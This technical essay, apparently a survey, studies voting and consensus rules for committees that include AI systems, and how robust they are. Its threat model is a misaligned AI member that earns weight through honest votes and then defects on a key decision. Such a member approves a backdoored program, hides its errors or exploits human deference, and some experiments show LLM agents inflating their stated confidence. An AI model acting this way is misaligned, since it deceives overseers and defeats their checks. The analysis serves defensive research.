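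This failure is consistent with the bound, which allows the group up to 27 mistakes after 28 rounds because the trusted member has made eight. The Bayesian weights are not much safer here. If the group knows that the others have competence 0.6, these weights would give the trusted member only 7.5 votes after twenty correct answers, but the group would still get about six of the next eight decisions wrong.

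The longer a member votes correctly, the longer it can control the group's decisions afterwards. By the same calculation, a hundred correct votes would let it cause about sixty wrong decisions. Littlestone and Warmuth's version for cases where the best member changes over time would limit this, because it stops reducing a member's weight once that weight falls below a set fraction of an equal share. With that fraction at 10%, the trusted member would lose control after about six wrong decisions, however long its record. However, the guarantee is weaker when a member really is perfect, since the limit for a group of eleven rises from eight mistakes to 24.

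Reducing a member's weight after it votes wrongly helps only if the group can survive the first wrong decisions. If the vote in round 21 approves a program whose backdoor gives an attacker lasting control of the group's computers, it doesn't help that the member would have lost its influence by round 33. Even the version with a floor gives the trusted member complete control of the round 21 vote.

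The algorithm also depends on the group learning which votes were correct. If nobody finds the backdoor, the member keeps its full weight, and the honest members who voted against the program may lose some of theirs because the group counts their votes as wrong. If the group learns each answer ten decisions late, the member's control lasts ten decisions longer. A misaligned member that can tell which errors will stay hidden can make only those errors and never lose any weight.

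### Tying influence to information contributed

In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) proposed a different safeguard for recommender systems, which use people's ratings to predict what someone else will like. A seller can create fake raters, known as shills, to promote a product. Resnick and Sami explain in a later summary that their design borrows from prediction markets, which reward participants for the changes they make to a shared forecast, and from learning algorithms that limit each participant's influence and adjust the limit over time.

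Raters act one after another on a shared estimate of the probability that a user will like an item. Each rater has a reputation R, which starts very low, and its report moves the estimate only a fraction β of the way towards the reported value, where β is R or 1, whichever is smaller. Once the user has given a verdict, the rater's reputation changes to

$$R+\beta\,(\text{loss of the earlier estimate}-\text{loss of the report})$$

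The loss is the squared distance from the truth, counted as 1 if the user liked the item and 0 if not.

A rater gains reputation only by improving on what the system already knew, so repeating an earlier rater's opinion earns little. Because the loss is squared, moving the estimate part of the way toward the rater's report improves it by at least as much as the reputation the rater gains, or worsens it by no more than the reputation the rater loses. A rater's total contribution is therefore at least its final reputation minus its starting reputation. Reputation can never become negative, because losses lie between 0 and 1, so a rater's net damage cannot exceed the small reputation it started with, however it mixes honest and false reports.

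Suppose the estimate for the correct verdict is 50% before each of a rater's reports, and the rater starts with a reputation of 0.01. Each confident, correct report raises its reputation by a quarter, so twenty of them bring it to 0.87. If the rater then lies with full confidence, the estimate drops to 7%. The next two lies lower it only to 39% and 47%, because each lie removes three-quarters of the rater's remaining reputation. A group that acts on whichever option is above 50% would still choose wrongly each time, so the limiter protects best when other members have already moved the estimate well away from 50%.

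The guarantee covers only a rater's net effect, so a rater that has contributed a lot can still do a lot of damage. When a rater's reputation is above 1, each correct report raises it by 0.25 and each lie lowers it by 0.75, so three honest reports offset one lie told at full influence.

This accounting assumes that the system receives honest verdicts from the user and that errors on different items are equally harmful. If some errors did more harm than others, a rater could build its reputation on trivial items and then use it to mislead the user on an important one. The accounting also assumes a limit on the number of shills, since each new identity gets its own starting reputation. To withstand n shills, a system has to set each starting reputation at roughly 1/n of the damage it can accept.

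The drawback is that the system largely ignores honest newcomers' early reports. Reputation grows by a percentage at first, so the delay before a rater has full influence increases with log n, where n is the number of shills. According to a project summary by IGERT, an American graduate training programme, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any recommender system that withstands n shills must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater.

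*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for a related problem, in which users repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions and does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee applies to every group of honest users at once, even if different groups want incompatible things.

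### False feedback and strategic members

The weighted majority algorithm belongs to the field of online learning, where later work has studied unreliable feedback. Researchers in this field usually measure performance by regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (Zhang and Cutkosky, 2025) studies a learner whose feedback may contain errors from any source, including deliberate interference. If the learner knows how large the true feedback signals can be, its regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T + k, where k measures the total corruption. Average regret per round therefore still approaches zero if corruption becomes rare, but not if an adversary can corrupt a fixed share of the rounds.

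*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) studies a learner that follows a single expert and tries to infer the expert's goals from its actions. A round is corrupted when the expert's action is worse, by the expert's own criterion, than the learner's recommendation. Regret grows at most in proportion to d + C, where d is the number of dimensions of the problem and C is the total corruption. This limit would help little against a misaligned member, because such a member acts well by its own criterion when it votes against the group.

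Members may also misreport to gain influence. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) presents a lottery that removes this incentive, even for experts who plan many rounds ahead. The lottery hands out points over time, and each expert wants to finish with fewer points than any rival. An expert's best strategy in each round is to report what it believes. The result applies to experts who care about being selected. A misaligned member may want to be selected only so that it can cause a particular wrong decision, and once it has enough influence to do so, the lottery gives it no reason to stay honest.

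## Weights from stated confidence: experiments with groups of language models

A member's record shows how well it did on past questions, but not how likely it is to be right on the present one. Members can instead state how confident they are in each answer, and the group can give confident answers more weight. If stated confidence were honest and accurate, this would fix the weakness of weighting by average competence, because members could ask for less weight on the questions they find hard. Several researchers have tried confidence weighting with groups of language models. However, a misaligned member can claim any confidence it likes.

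### A claim to withstand six bad members out of seven

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose CP-WBFT, which weights answers by confidence. They report that it works even when six of seven members (85.7%) are malicious, whereas the classical limit for Byzantine faults is just under one third.

The method measures confidence in one of two ways. With a prompt-based probe, the model is prompted to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. An internal probe is a simple classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right, using the numbers the model computes while writing it. The classifier's predictions were correct about 85% of the time on maths questions and 93 to 95% of the time on safety questions.

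Each member then switches to a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher confidence than its own. The group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break a tie. An answer backed by one member with a confidence of 0.95 therefore beats an answer backed by six members with 0.90. This is close to the expert rule, with a new expert chosen by confidence for each question.

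The next table gives the results for groups of seven with six "malicious" members. Members exchange answers only with their neighbours in the network. In a star network, one central member is connected to all the others, which are not connected to one another.

| Network | Maths, stated confidence: group right | Safety, stated confidence: group right | Safety, stated confidence: members right, before → after | Either test, internal probe: members right after |
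|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 90% | 30% | 26% → 30% | 100% |
| Star, honest member at the centre | 100% | 30% | 21% → 43% | 100% |
| Random | 100% | 30% | 24% → 23% | 57% |
| Layered | 90% | 30% | 30% → 36% | 57% |
| Tree | 100% | 20% | 20% → 9% | 57% |
| Chain | 100% | 40% | 31% → 31% | 43% |
| Star, honest member at the edge | 90% | 20% | 17% → 4% | 29% |

With the internal probe, the group's answer was right every time in every network.

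These results do not overturn the classical limits, because the "malicious" members were weaker models, not adversaries, and received the same instructions as the "honest" member. In the tests of stated confidence, the honest member was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. In the internal-probe tests, the honest member was Llama 3.1 and the other six were Llama 3, both with eight billion parameters.

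On maths questions, 70% of first answers in the fully connected group were right, so the six weaker models that served as "malicious" members must have been right at least 65% of the time. Real adversaries would not have supplied so many correct answers.

Each test also used only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues selected because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one tended to get them wrong. In the internal-probe tests, exactly one member in seven was right at the start, as would happen if the stronger model got every question right and the weaker one got every question wrong. The last column of the table therefore mostly reflects how many neighbours the honest member has. In a chain, the honest member and its two neighbours end up right, so three of the seven members (43%) are right. When the honest member is at the edge of a star, only it and the centre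 end up right (29%).

The prompt-based probe failed on the safety questions, which were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. The group handled only two to four of the ten questions correctly. In two of the networks, far fewer members were right after exchanging answers than before. The probe may have failed partly because the prompt for these questions asked how appropriate it would be to give a helpful answer, not how likely the answer was to be correct.

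Stated confidence can mislead a group even when it measures the right thing and everyone is honest. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of models on logic puzzles about characters who lie or tell the truth. In one team, the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reported more confidence than the strongest, a version of GPT-5-mini, so weighting by confidence would have favoured the weakest model. Across the paper's experiments, letting members see one another's confidence had no statistically significant effect on final accuracy.

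No rule that uses only answers and stated confidence could withstand six real adversaries out of seven members. If all six give the same wrong answer with the confidence that honest members would state, the rule receives the same inputs as when six honest members are right and one bad member is wrong. A rule that chose the lone honest member's answer in the first case would therefore choose the lone bad member's answer in the second.

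The internal probe is harder to manipulate because it does not depend on what a member claims. But it works only if the group can inspect every member's internal computations. Zheng and colleagues also trained it on ordinary mistakes. The tests included no model that could give the right answer but deliberately gave a wrong one, and such a model's internal computations may differ from those of a model that is simply mistaken.

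### One member that lies about its confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against an adversarial member. In most of its tests, the group has four copies of a strong model, two of a weaker one and one adversary. The adversary sends a weak model's reply to an unrelated question and always reports a confidence of 1.0.

Copies of GPT-5 (the strong members) and GPT-4o (the weaker ones) answered 30 commonsense questions. In a fully connected group, the strong members' accuracy fell from 85% before the exchange to 17% after it, and the weaker members' fell from 72% to 17%. The group as a whole was right 16.7% of the time. Members gave up correct answers for an irrelevant one because it came with a confidence of 1.0, which nobody could exceed.

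A single liar makes up only 14% of such a group, well below the one-third limit that CP-WBFT seemed to exceed.

### Members that score the answers they receive

Lee and colleagues' alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what members claim about their own answers. Each member judges the answers that it receives:

1. Every member answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
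2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer it receives with its own model. The prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently before scoring.
4. Among the answers that scored lower than its own, it discards the lowest ones, up to a limit of F. In these experiments F was three.
5. It answers again after reading its current answer and the remaining ones, with their scores. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that it is correct.

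Steps 2 to 5 repeat for six rounds, and Lee and colleagues then take a simple majority of all seven answers. The scores affect the answers members reach, but each member's vote counts equally.

With this method, the group whose accuracy on commonsense questions had been 16.7% reached 83.3%. The next table gives results for fully connected groups on five sets of questions. Its last three columns show the group's accuracy under each method and, for the Self-Anchored Consensus runs, a strong member's accuracy before any exchange.

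| Questions | Strong and weaker models | Adversaries | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus | One strong member alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the MATH benchmark | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 43.0% | 80.0% | 81% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 1 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 83% |
| MATH-500 (500 questions) | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 47.2% | 74.4% | 68% |
| AIME 2025 competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0% | 76.7% | 74% |
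| HMMT 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 Sol, none | 3 | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100% |

Self-Anchored Consensus clearly beats CP-WBFT, but it mostly preserves the accuracy that a strong member already had. Lee and colleagues compare it only with CP-WBFT, not with a simple majority vote before any discussion. That vote would have been right on every HMMT question, because the four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were right on all of them at the start and held four of the seven votes. Six rounds of discussion lowered accuracy to 93.3% and raised the number of model calls from seven to 91.

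Discussion helped more on MATH-500, where the weaker members' scores rose from 42% to 55% and the group scored six points higher than a strong member alone.

The filter has a mathematical guarantee if no member has more than F bad neighbours and the network is densely enough connected. Every answer a member keeps then has a score at least as high as the lowest score that member gave to a reliable member's answer. In a fully connected group of seven, the guarantee allows for up to three bad members, which is no more than a simple majority could withstand if the other members were always correct.

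The guarantee applies to scores and doesn't ensure that answers are correct. If a member finds a wrong answer as convincing as a right one, the wrong answer passes the filter. Lee and colleagues also point out that an overconfident member may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong.

Scoring by receivers is therefore least reliable when the sender is much more capable than they are. Suppose an ordinary member of the example committee, with a competence of 0.6, checks the AI system's vote by working out the answer itself. It would agree with the honest system 59.8% of the time and with one that is always wrong 40% of the time. Its check contains no more information than its own vote. Scoring can do better when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with many mathematical solutions, but confirming that a program has no hidden backdoor may be as hard as looking for one from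 scratch.

These experiments hardly test that case, because a weak model's reply to an unrelated question is easy to reject. A capable adversary would give a plausible answer to the right question and write its argument to score well.

### Separate evaluators and reputations

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which some members of the group answer and others judge the answers. The evaluators rate every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or its own logic. The system combines their ratings with a geometric median, the point whose total distance to all the ratings is smallest. A few extreme ratings move this point much less than they would move an average.

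In one worked example, eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of colluders, who gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to the others. The system picked a correct answer with up to six colluders but the bad one with seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. With three to six colluders, some honest members' answers scored below the bad one, so the result depended on having a very good answer. Jo and Park warn that disagreement among honest evaluators makes the method more vulnerable.

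DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Small open models wrote the answers, and the evaluators included some of the strongest models then available. The evaluators were therefore more capable than the members they judged, the reverse of the example committee.

Trusted MultiLLMN, another system that Jo and Park describe, uses reputation instead of separate evaluators. A leader proposes an answer, and the other members vote for it if they judge it better than their own. Votes count in proportion to reputation, and an answer needs more than two-thirds of the honest members' total weight. As with weights learned from past performance, a member could build a good reputation and then use it to push through a wrong answer.

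A group can also learn whose messages to pass on. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) tested groups of three in which one member deliberately gave wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 2.86 percentage points with a learned communication pattern and by 8.57 to 10 points with three other methods. These figures fit a test of 70 questions, which would make the drops two questions with the learned pattern and six or seven with the others. A member that is always wrong is also the easiest kind to learn to ignore.

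### Majorities that outvote a correct minority

The case for unequal weight remains strong when one member is right and the rest are wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Three models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks and debated each one for two rounds. After the debate, they were split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone member was right on 175 of them (25.5%).

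Simple majority was right on 74.3% of all questions. A rule that sided with the minority exactly when the minority was right would have reached 84.3%, so weighting the votes could have added at most ten percentage points. On the remaining 15.7%, neither side had the right answer, so no weighting could have helped. He and colleagues blame errors that the models share, but a correct minority in 25.5% of splits is not enough to establish this. Three independent members of competence 0.745, choosing between two options, would produce a correct minority in exactly the same share of splits.

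Recovering those ten points is difficult. Always siding with the lone member would have lowered accuracy by 19.16 points. Letting GPT-4o read the debates and decide lowered accuracy by 1.37 points, because GPT-4o overturned 94 correct majorities and only 70 wrong ones.

He and colleagues did better with a small statistical model that uses 22 features of the debate, including whether the lone member kept its position, whether it made new arguments, and how often other members endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by rating the arguments. The model overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. This figure may be somewhat too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With one cut-off for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.08 points.

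Most of the potential gain therefore depends on knowing when to give the lone member more weight, and the best method tested achieved only about a sixth of that gain.

He and colleagues included no adversaries in their experiments. Under simple majority, one adversary among three members cannot defeat two honest members who agree. A rule that sometimes overturns the majority removes that protection, and an adversary could learn to argue in the way the rule rewards. In six of the nine cases where the model wrongly overturned a majority, the mistaken minority member had behaved much as correct minorities do.

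*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found the same trade-off in discussions without formal weights. Teams of models ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the Moon or at sea. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, yet the team's performance hardly changed. The paper suggests that compromising, which stops teams from using their best member's knowledge, may also dilute a saboteur's contribution. Teams that learned to follow their expert might lose this protection if the expert were the saboteur.

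### Adversaries that know the answer

Most of these experiments used models well behind the current frontier, and newer models have overtaken even GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiments also used questions with known answers, so an adversary's mistakes are easy to count and often easy for other members to notice. More seriously, the experiments seldom make the most capable member the adversary, even though competence weights give that member the most power.

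Two newer studies come closer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one model decides after hearing from five others. Most models resisted one or two adversaries, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five were adversaries. More capable models often resisted a minority better, then lost accuracy more steeply once the adversaries had a majority. The study also varied the size of the model used for the three adversaries, but it measured a single model's judgement, so it does not test what happens when a strong adversary holds a large share of the votes.

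*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) makes adversaries well informed regardless of their ability. In groups of three, one or two members are instructed to argue against the correct answer, and they can choose whichever wrong answer they find easiest to defend. When the instructions instead named a particular wrong answer to a general-knowledge question, the model argued for a different wrong answer about 75% of the time. When adversaries could choose, 87 to 100% of their first proposals were wrong, depending on the type of question and the number of adversaries.

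Some of these adversaries keep the same seats on every question, including the calibration questions, so the group can see them misbehave and lower their weight. Others move to random seats on each question, so no seat has a reliable record. Neither kind answers the calibration questions honestly and then defects. An experiment that tested the danger in the example committee would have to let the most capable model gain its weight by answering honestly, then turn against the group on questions that the other members cannot easily check.

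## Deference and shared faults: influence beyond a member's own vote

Giving each of a committee's eleven members one vote does not stop a single member from controlling the committee if the others follow its advice, or if several members run the same software and fail together.

### Copying an opinion leader

In an opinion-leader model, each member copies a leader's choice with probability r and otherwise follows its own judgement, which is right with probability p. Grofman and colleagues included such a leader in their 1983 review. According to Karge's *Bridging Dependence* (2026), Boland, Proschan and Tong gave the leader the same competence as the members in their 1989 version, and later work dropped that restriction. The leader in the standard model has no vote, so it can represent an AI adviser.

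If the leader always recommends the wrong option, a member votes correctly only when it does not copy and its own judgement is right. The majority in a large group is therefore reliable only if

$$(1-r)\,p > \tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r < 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

This is the same limit as for the share of adversaries under simple majority, because a member who copies a wrong leader votes as an adversary would. At competence 0.6, the limit is one in six. Below it, a large group is almost always right whatever the leader recommends, but above it the group's decision matches the leader's recommendation, right or wrong.

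*To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to members of unequal competence. Karge's general version also lets members choose among more than two options. Copying must then stay below Δ/(1+Δ), where Δ is the average margin by which members, judging for themselves, favour the correct option over any other. With two options, Δ is 2p−1, which gives the same limit as before.

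In the example committee, the limit is lower if the AI system also has an equal vote. When the system votes wrongly, the ten other members cast 6(1−r) correct votes on average. That average falls below half of the eleven votes once r exceeds 1/12, or about 8%. The next table shows how often the committee is right, with a coin toss settling ties when the system has no vote.

| Chance that each member copies | One vote, honest system | One vote, adversarial system | No vote, honest system | No vote, adversarial system |
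|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 63.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 47.8% | 80.9% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 94.6% | 26.2% | 89.6% | 37.9% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 9.9% |

Taking away the system's vote does little to protect the committee once the other members rely on its advice. If they copy an adversarial system half the time, the committee is right 4.7% of the time when the system has a vote and 9.9% when it doesn't. A system with one vote that others copy half the time does about as much damage as one with a formal weight of 6.8 votes that nobody copies.

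### How often people adopt wrong AI advice

In the model, r is also the chance that a member who disagrees with the leader switches to the leader's answer. Experiments that record how often people change their answers after receiving AI advice therefore give a rough estimate of r.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on advice from language models. The experiments varied how confident participants were in their initial answers and whether they learned the correct answers as they went along. With feedback, a consistently unhelpful model still persuaded participants 61% of the time when they had low confidence, but only 21% of the time, not significantly above chance, when they were very confident. Without feedback, models changed participants' minds in 89% of the final trials when confidence was low and 44% when it was high,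 and a model that had been wrong in the last four trials was as persuasive as one that had been right.

These rates are far above the limit of one in six for members of competence 0.6, except for the 21%, which may be mostly chance. Feedback made people rely less on bad models, but it would not expose an adviser that gives honest advice until an important decision and then misleads them.

People also seem to trust AI advisers more readily than human ones. In the fourth experiment, reliance on the models was already 83% in the first trial. Human advisers who gave helpful advice persuaded participants less often than models that gave advice of mixed quality.

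Bad advice can also turn abstentions into wrong votes. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice, most of it wrong, almost stopped participants from answering "I don't know". When accuracy earned no reward, participants with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. They also reported higher confidence. Rewarding accuracy made them seek advice less often and answer more accurately, though they still said "I don't know" much less often than participants without AI.

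Uninformed members who abstain leave the decision to informed ones. If an adviser instead persuades all the uninformed members to vote for the same wrong option, they become a bloc. Both studies measured individual answers, however, and people might be more careful on a committee that discusses its decisions.

### When deference makes a group more accurate

Ignoring good advice also reduces accuracy. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that relying too little on AI can do as much harm as relying on it too much, although researchers have studied underreliance less. In the example committee, an honest system with one vote raises accuracy from 83.2% to 98.4% if the others copy it half the time.

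Copying makes an individual member more accurate whenever the leader is more competent than that member. The group needs more than this, because members who copy a mistake all make it together. Write G for the group's accuracy without copying, A for its accuracy with copying when the leader is right, and D for its accuracy with copying when the leader is wrong. Deference helps if the leader's competence exceeds

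$$\frac{G-D}{A-D}$$

Suppose ten members, each right 60% of the time, sometimes copy a leader who has no vote. For copying to make the group more accurate, the leader's competence must exceed 64% if members copy 10% of the time, 68% if they copy 25% of the time, and 72% if they copy half the time. If they always copy, the leader must be right more than 73.3% of the time, which is how often the group would be right without a leader.

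The larger the group, the more competent a leader must be for members to copy the leader without making the group less accurate. If 1,001 members of competence 0.6 copy an honest leader of competence 0.99 half the time, the group's accuracy falls from more than 99.9% to about 99%. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) likewise argues that Condorcet's theorem can fail when a leader's opinions are reliable.

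As with log-odds weights, the leader's competence has to account for the chance that it is misaligned. Suppose the AI system is right 99% of the time if honest and never if adversarial. Copying it half the time then improves the ten members' average accuracy if the chance that it is adversarial is below about 27%. But if it is adversarial, the committee will be right only 9.9% of the time.

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that deference need not make votes dependent. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time, and two members each agree with the leader on 60% of questions. Each member is right 60% of the time, and both are right 36% of the time, the same rate as for independent votes. Estlund compares them with members who do not defer and are right 55% of the time, so deference has made them more accurate without making their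 votes dependent.

To achieve this, members have to be good at choosing when to disagree with the leader. If a member agrees with a leader of competence x on a randomly chosen share y of questions, its own competence is

$$xy+(1-x)(1-y)$$

If a leader is right 70% of the time, and a member agrees with the leader 70% of the time whether or not the leader is right, the member is right 58% of the time. Estlund's condition for deference not to undermine independence is that members who agree with the leader at least half the time are right at least as often as they agree with the leader. Here the member would have to be right 70% of the time. People who cannot tell good AI advice from bad will not meet this condition.

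Even in Estlund's favourable example, the two members are poor protection against the leader's mistakes. When the leader is wrong, they are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. Their votes are independent when averaged over all questions, but not on the questions the leader gets wrong.

### Correlated votes

Members can also make the same mistake without copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot stops members from influencing one another's votes but does not make those votes independent, because members may have read the same evidence or learned the same methods.

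Covariance measures how far two members tend to be right on the same questions. If n votes have average variance v and average covariance c between pairs, the variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\frac{v}{n}+\left(1-\frac1n\right)c$$

Adding members shrinks the first term, but the second stays close to c. If c also tends to zero, the share of correct votes converges to the members' average competence, and the majority becomes reliable if that average is above one half.

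*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) summarises Krishna Ladha's results on this problem from the 1990s. In 1992 Ladha showed that majority voting still becomes reliable in large groups if the average covariance between votes is small enough. In 1993 he proved a version for exchangeable voters, where every set of voters of a given size has the same joint probabilities of being right. Such a group is equivalent to one whose members all have the same competence, which varies at random between questions, and who vote independently once that competence is fixed. The varying competence can represent a common source of information.

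In 1995 Ladha studied opinions that spread by contagion, as did Sven Berg. In one of their models, each opinion makes the next member more likely to share it. Such a group is more reliable than one member, but its accuracy does not approach certainty as the group grows. Pivato extended the covariance result to many other voting rules and showed that it still holds when members discuss their views, if nobody has too much influence over the others.

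The correlation between members' correctness is a poor guide to a group's accuracy. Karge shows that this correlation is r² when each member copies, with probability r, a leader as competent as themselves. At competence 0.6, a correlation just above 0.028 is enough to reduce a very large group's accuracy from almost 100% to 60%. If members instead vote independently on each question, with competence 0.9 on half of all questions and 0.55 on the rest, the correlation is about 0.15, yet a large group is almost always right because competence stays above one half on every question.

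Correlation can be even lower when the leader is very competent, because the covariance is r² times the variance of the leader's own correctness, which is small if the leader is almost always right. If members of competence 0.6 copy a leader of competence 0.99 half the time, the correlation is only about 0.015, although the leader decides almost every vote in a large group. A committee that checked past votes for shared errors would find little sign of the leader's control.

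### Five seats running one model

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the extreme case of a common influence, in which many voters follow the same source, the group's decision reproduces that source's view, and extra voters add little information. Copies of one AI model can have this effect without communicating, because a shared flaw can lead them all to make the same mistake when they receive the same evidence.

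Suppose copies of one model with competence 0.9 hold five of the eleven seats on a committee and always vote alike. The other six members have competence 0.6 and vote independently. Each member has one vote, but the copies act like a single member with five votes. When the model is right, the committee needs only one more correct vote. When the model is wrong, the committee is right only if all six other members are, which happens 4.7% of the time.

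The next table compares this committee with two alternatives. In the last column, an attacker makes one model always vote wrongly, so every copy of that model does too.

| Seats held by AI models | All models honest | One model compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 90.1% | 4.7% |
| Five different models with independent errors | 96.7% | 89.6% |
| One model, with the other four seats removed | 79.3% | 54.4% |

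Five different models are better than five copies of one model in both columns. The copies nearly triple the committee's error rate even when everyone is honest, and a flaw in the shared model affects all five seats. An attacker can control every outcome by capturing the shared model and one other member, whereas with different models the attacker would have to capture six members.

Removing four of the five copies protects much better against a compromised model but lowers accuracy by almost eleven percentage points when the model is honest. An honest model of competence 0.9 among members of competence 0.6 should have about five votes, so copies are not wasteful in themselves. The danger is that a committee may mistake them for five separate safeguards.

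The flaw can spread beyond the five seats if the other members ask the same model for advice. If each of them copies the model's answer one time in four, the committee is right in less than 1% of the cases where the model is wrong.

### How often different models share errors

Replacing copies with models from different companies would solve this problem only if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets to test whether different models' errors are correlated. For multiple-choice questions, it measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

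| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in 1,800 pairs. Their ratings also differed from human ratings in similar ways.

Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same company, used the same base architecture or had similar sizes. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. They estimate that two Helm models from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore make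 a committee less diverse than expected.

Using another model as a checker can fail for the same reason. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since one wrong option may be more tempting than the others to anyone. The measure is also uninformative for a vote between two options, where two wrong members always choose the same answer. The outcome of such a vote depends on whether models are wrong on the same questions.

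*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this more directly by comparing GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The average was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after the study removed those whose answers might have leaked into training data. The study cites earlier research for a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but it did not test people on these questions. A surprising event also makes every forecaster wrong at once, so the correlation does not have to come from a shared flaw in the models.

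Shared errors also limited a larger panel in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would have produced a correct majority about 95% of the time.

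The three models that He and colleagues tested were all wrong on the same 15.7% of questions, whereas independent models with the same average accuracy would all have been wrong on at most about 3%. However, some of these shared mistakes may have arisen because models adopted one another's wrong answers during their debates.

All four studies measured ordinary mistakes, mostly by models that newer ones have overtaken. They do not show how often models from different companies would share a misaligned goal or fall for the same attack. For ordinary mistakes, though, five models from five companies are unlikely to reach the 96.7% accuracy calculated by assuming independent errors.

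## Byzantine agreement: fault limits by number and by weight

The voting rules discussed so far rely on all members seeing the same votes. This can fail if members send their votes to one another and each keeps its own count, because a bad member can then tell half the group that it votes for A and the other half that it votes for B. Honest members who apply the same rule may then reach opposite decisions.

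Engineers at the research institute SRI International met this problem in the 1970s while building SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for controlling aircraft. Its processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests, and the designers at first assumed that simple majority votes would be enough. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed that majority votes were not enough and worked out how many faulty processors a group can tolerate. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack a city.

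A Byzantine fault can be anything from a broken sensor to an adversarial member that tells every other member a different lie. The group has n members, of whom f are faulty. Honest members follow the agreed procedure and report their own best judgement.

### Broadcast and agreement on votes

In the *broadcast* problem, one member has a value to send to all the others. A solution has to meet two conditions:

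- **Agreement:** all honest members end up with the same value.
- **Validity:** if the sender is honest, that value is the one it sent.

In the other version, every member starts with a value of its own, such as a vote. Huang, Pettie and Zhu (2022), in *Byzantine Agreement in Polynomial Time with Near-Optimal Resilience*, state the corresponding conditions:

- **Agreement:** all honest members decide on the same value.
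- **Validity:** if they all start with the same value, they decide on that one.

A group can solve the second problem by having every member broadcast its vote. The honest members then hold identical lists of votes and can apply the same rule, such as simple majority. But the result is valid only if the honest votes outnumber the faulty ones.

Even if everyone reads the same display, they can get different values when the display fails. Lamport and colleagues describe a faulty device that puts a borderline signal on a shared wire, so some processors read it as 0 and others as 1.

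### Why three members cannot cope with one liar

Suppose a chair has to tell Ann and Bob whether to approve or reject a program, and one of the three may be faulty. Consider three cases:

1. The chair is honest and tells both to approve. Bob is faulty and tells Ann that the chair said "reject". Validity requires Ann to approve.
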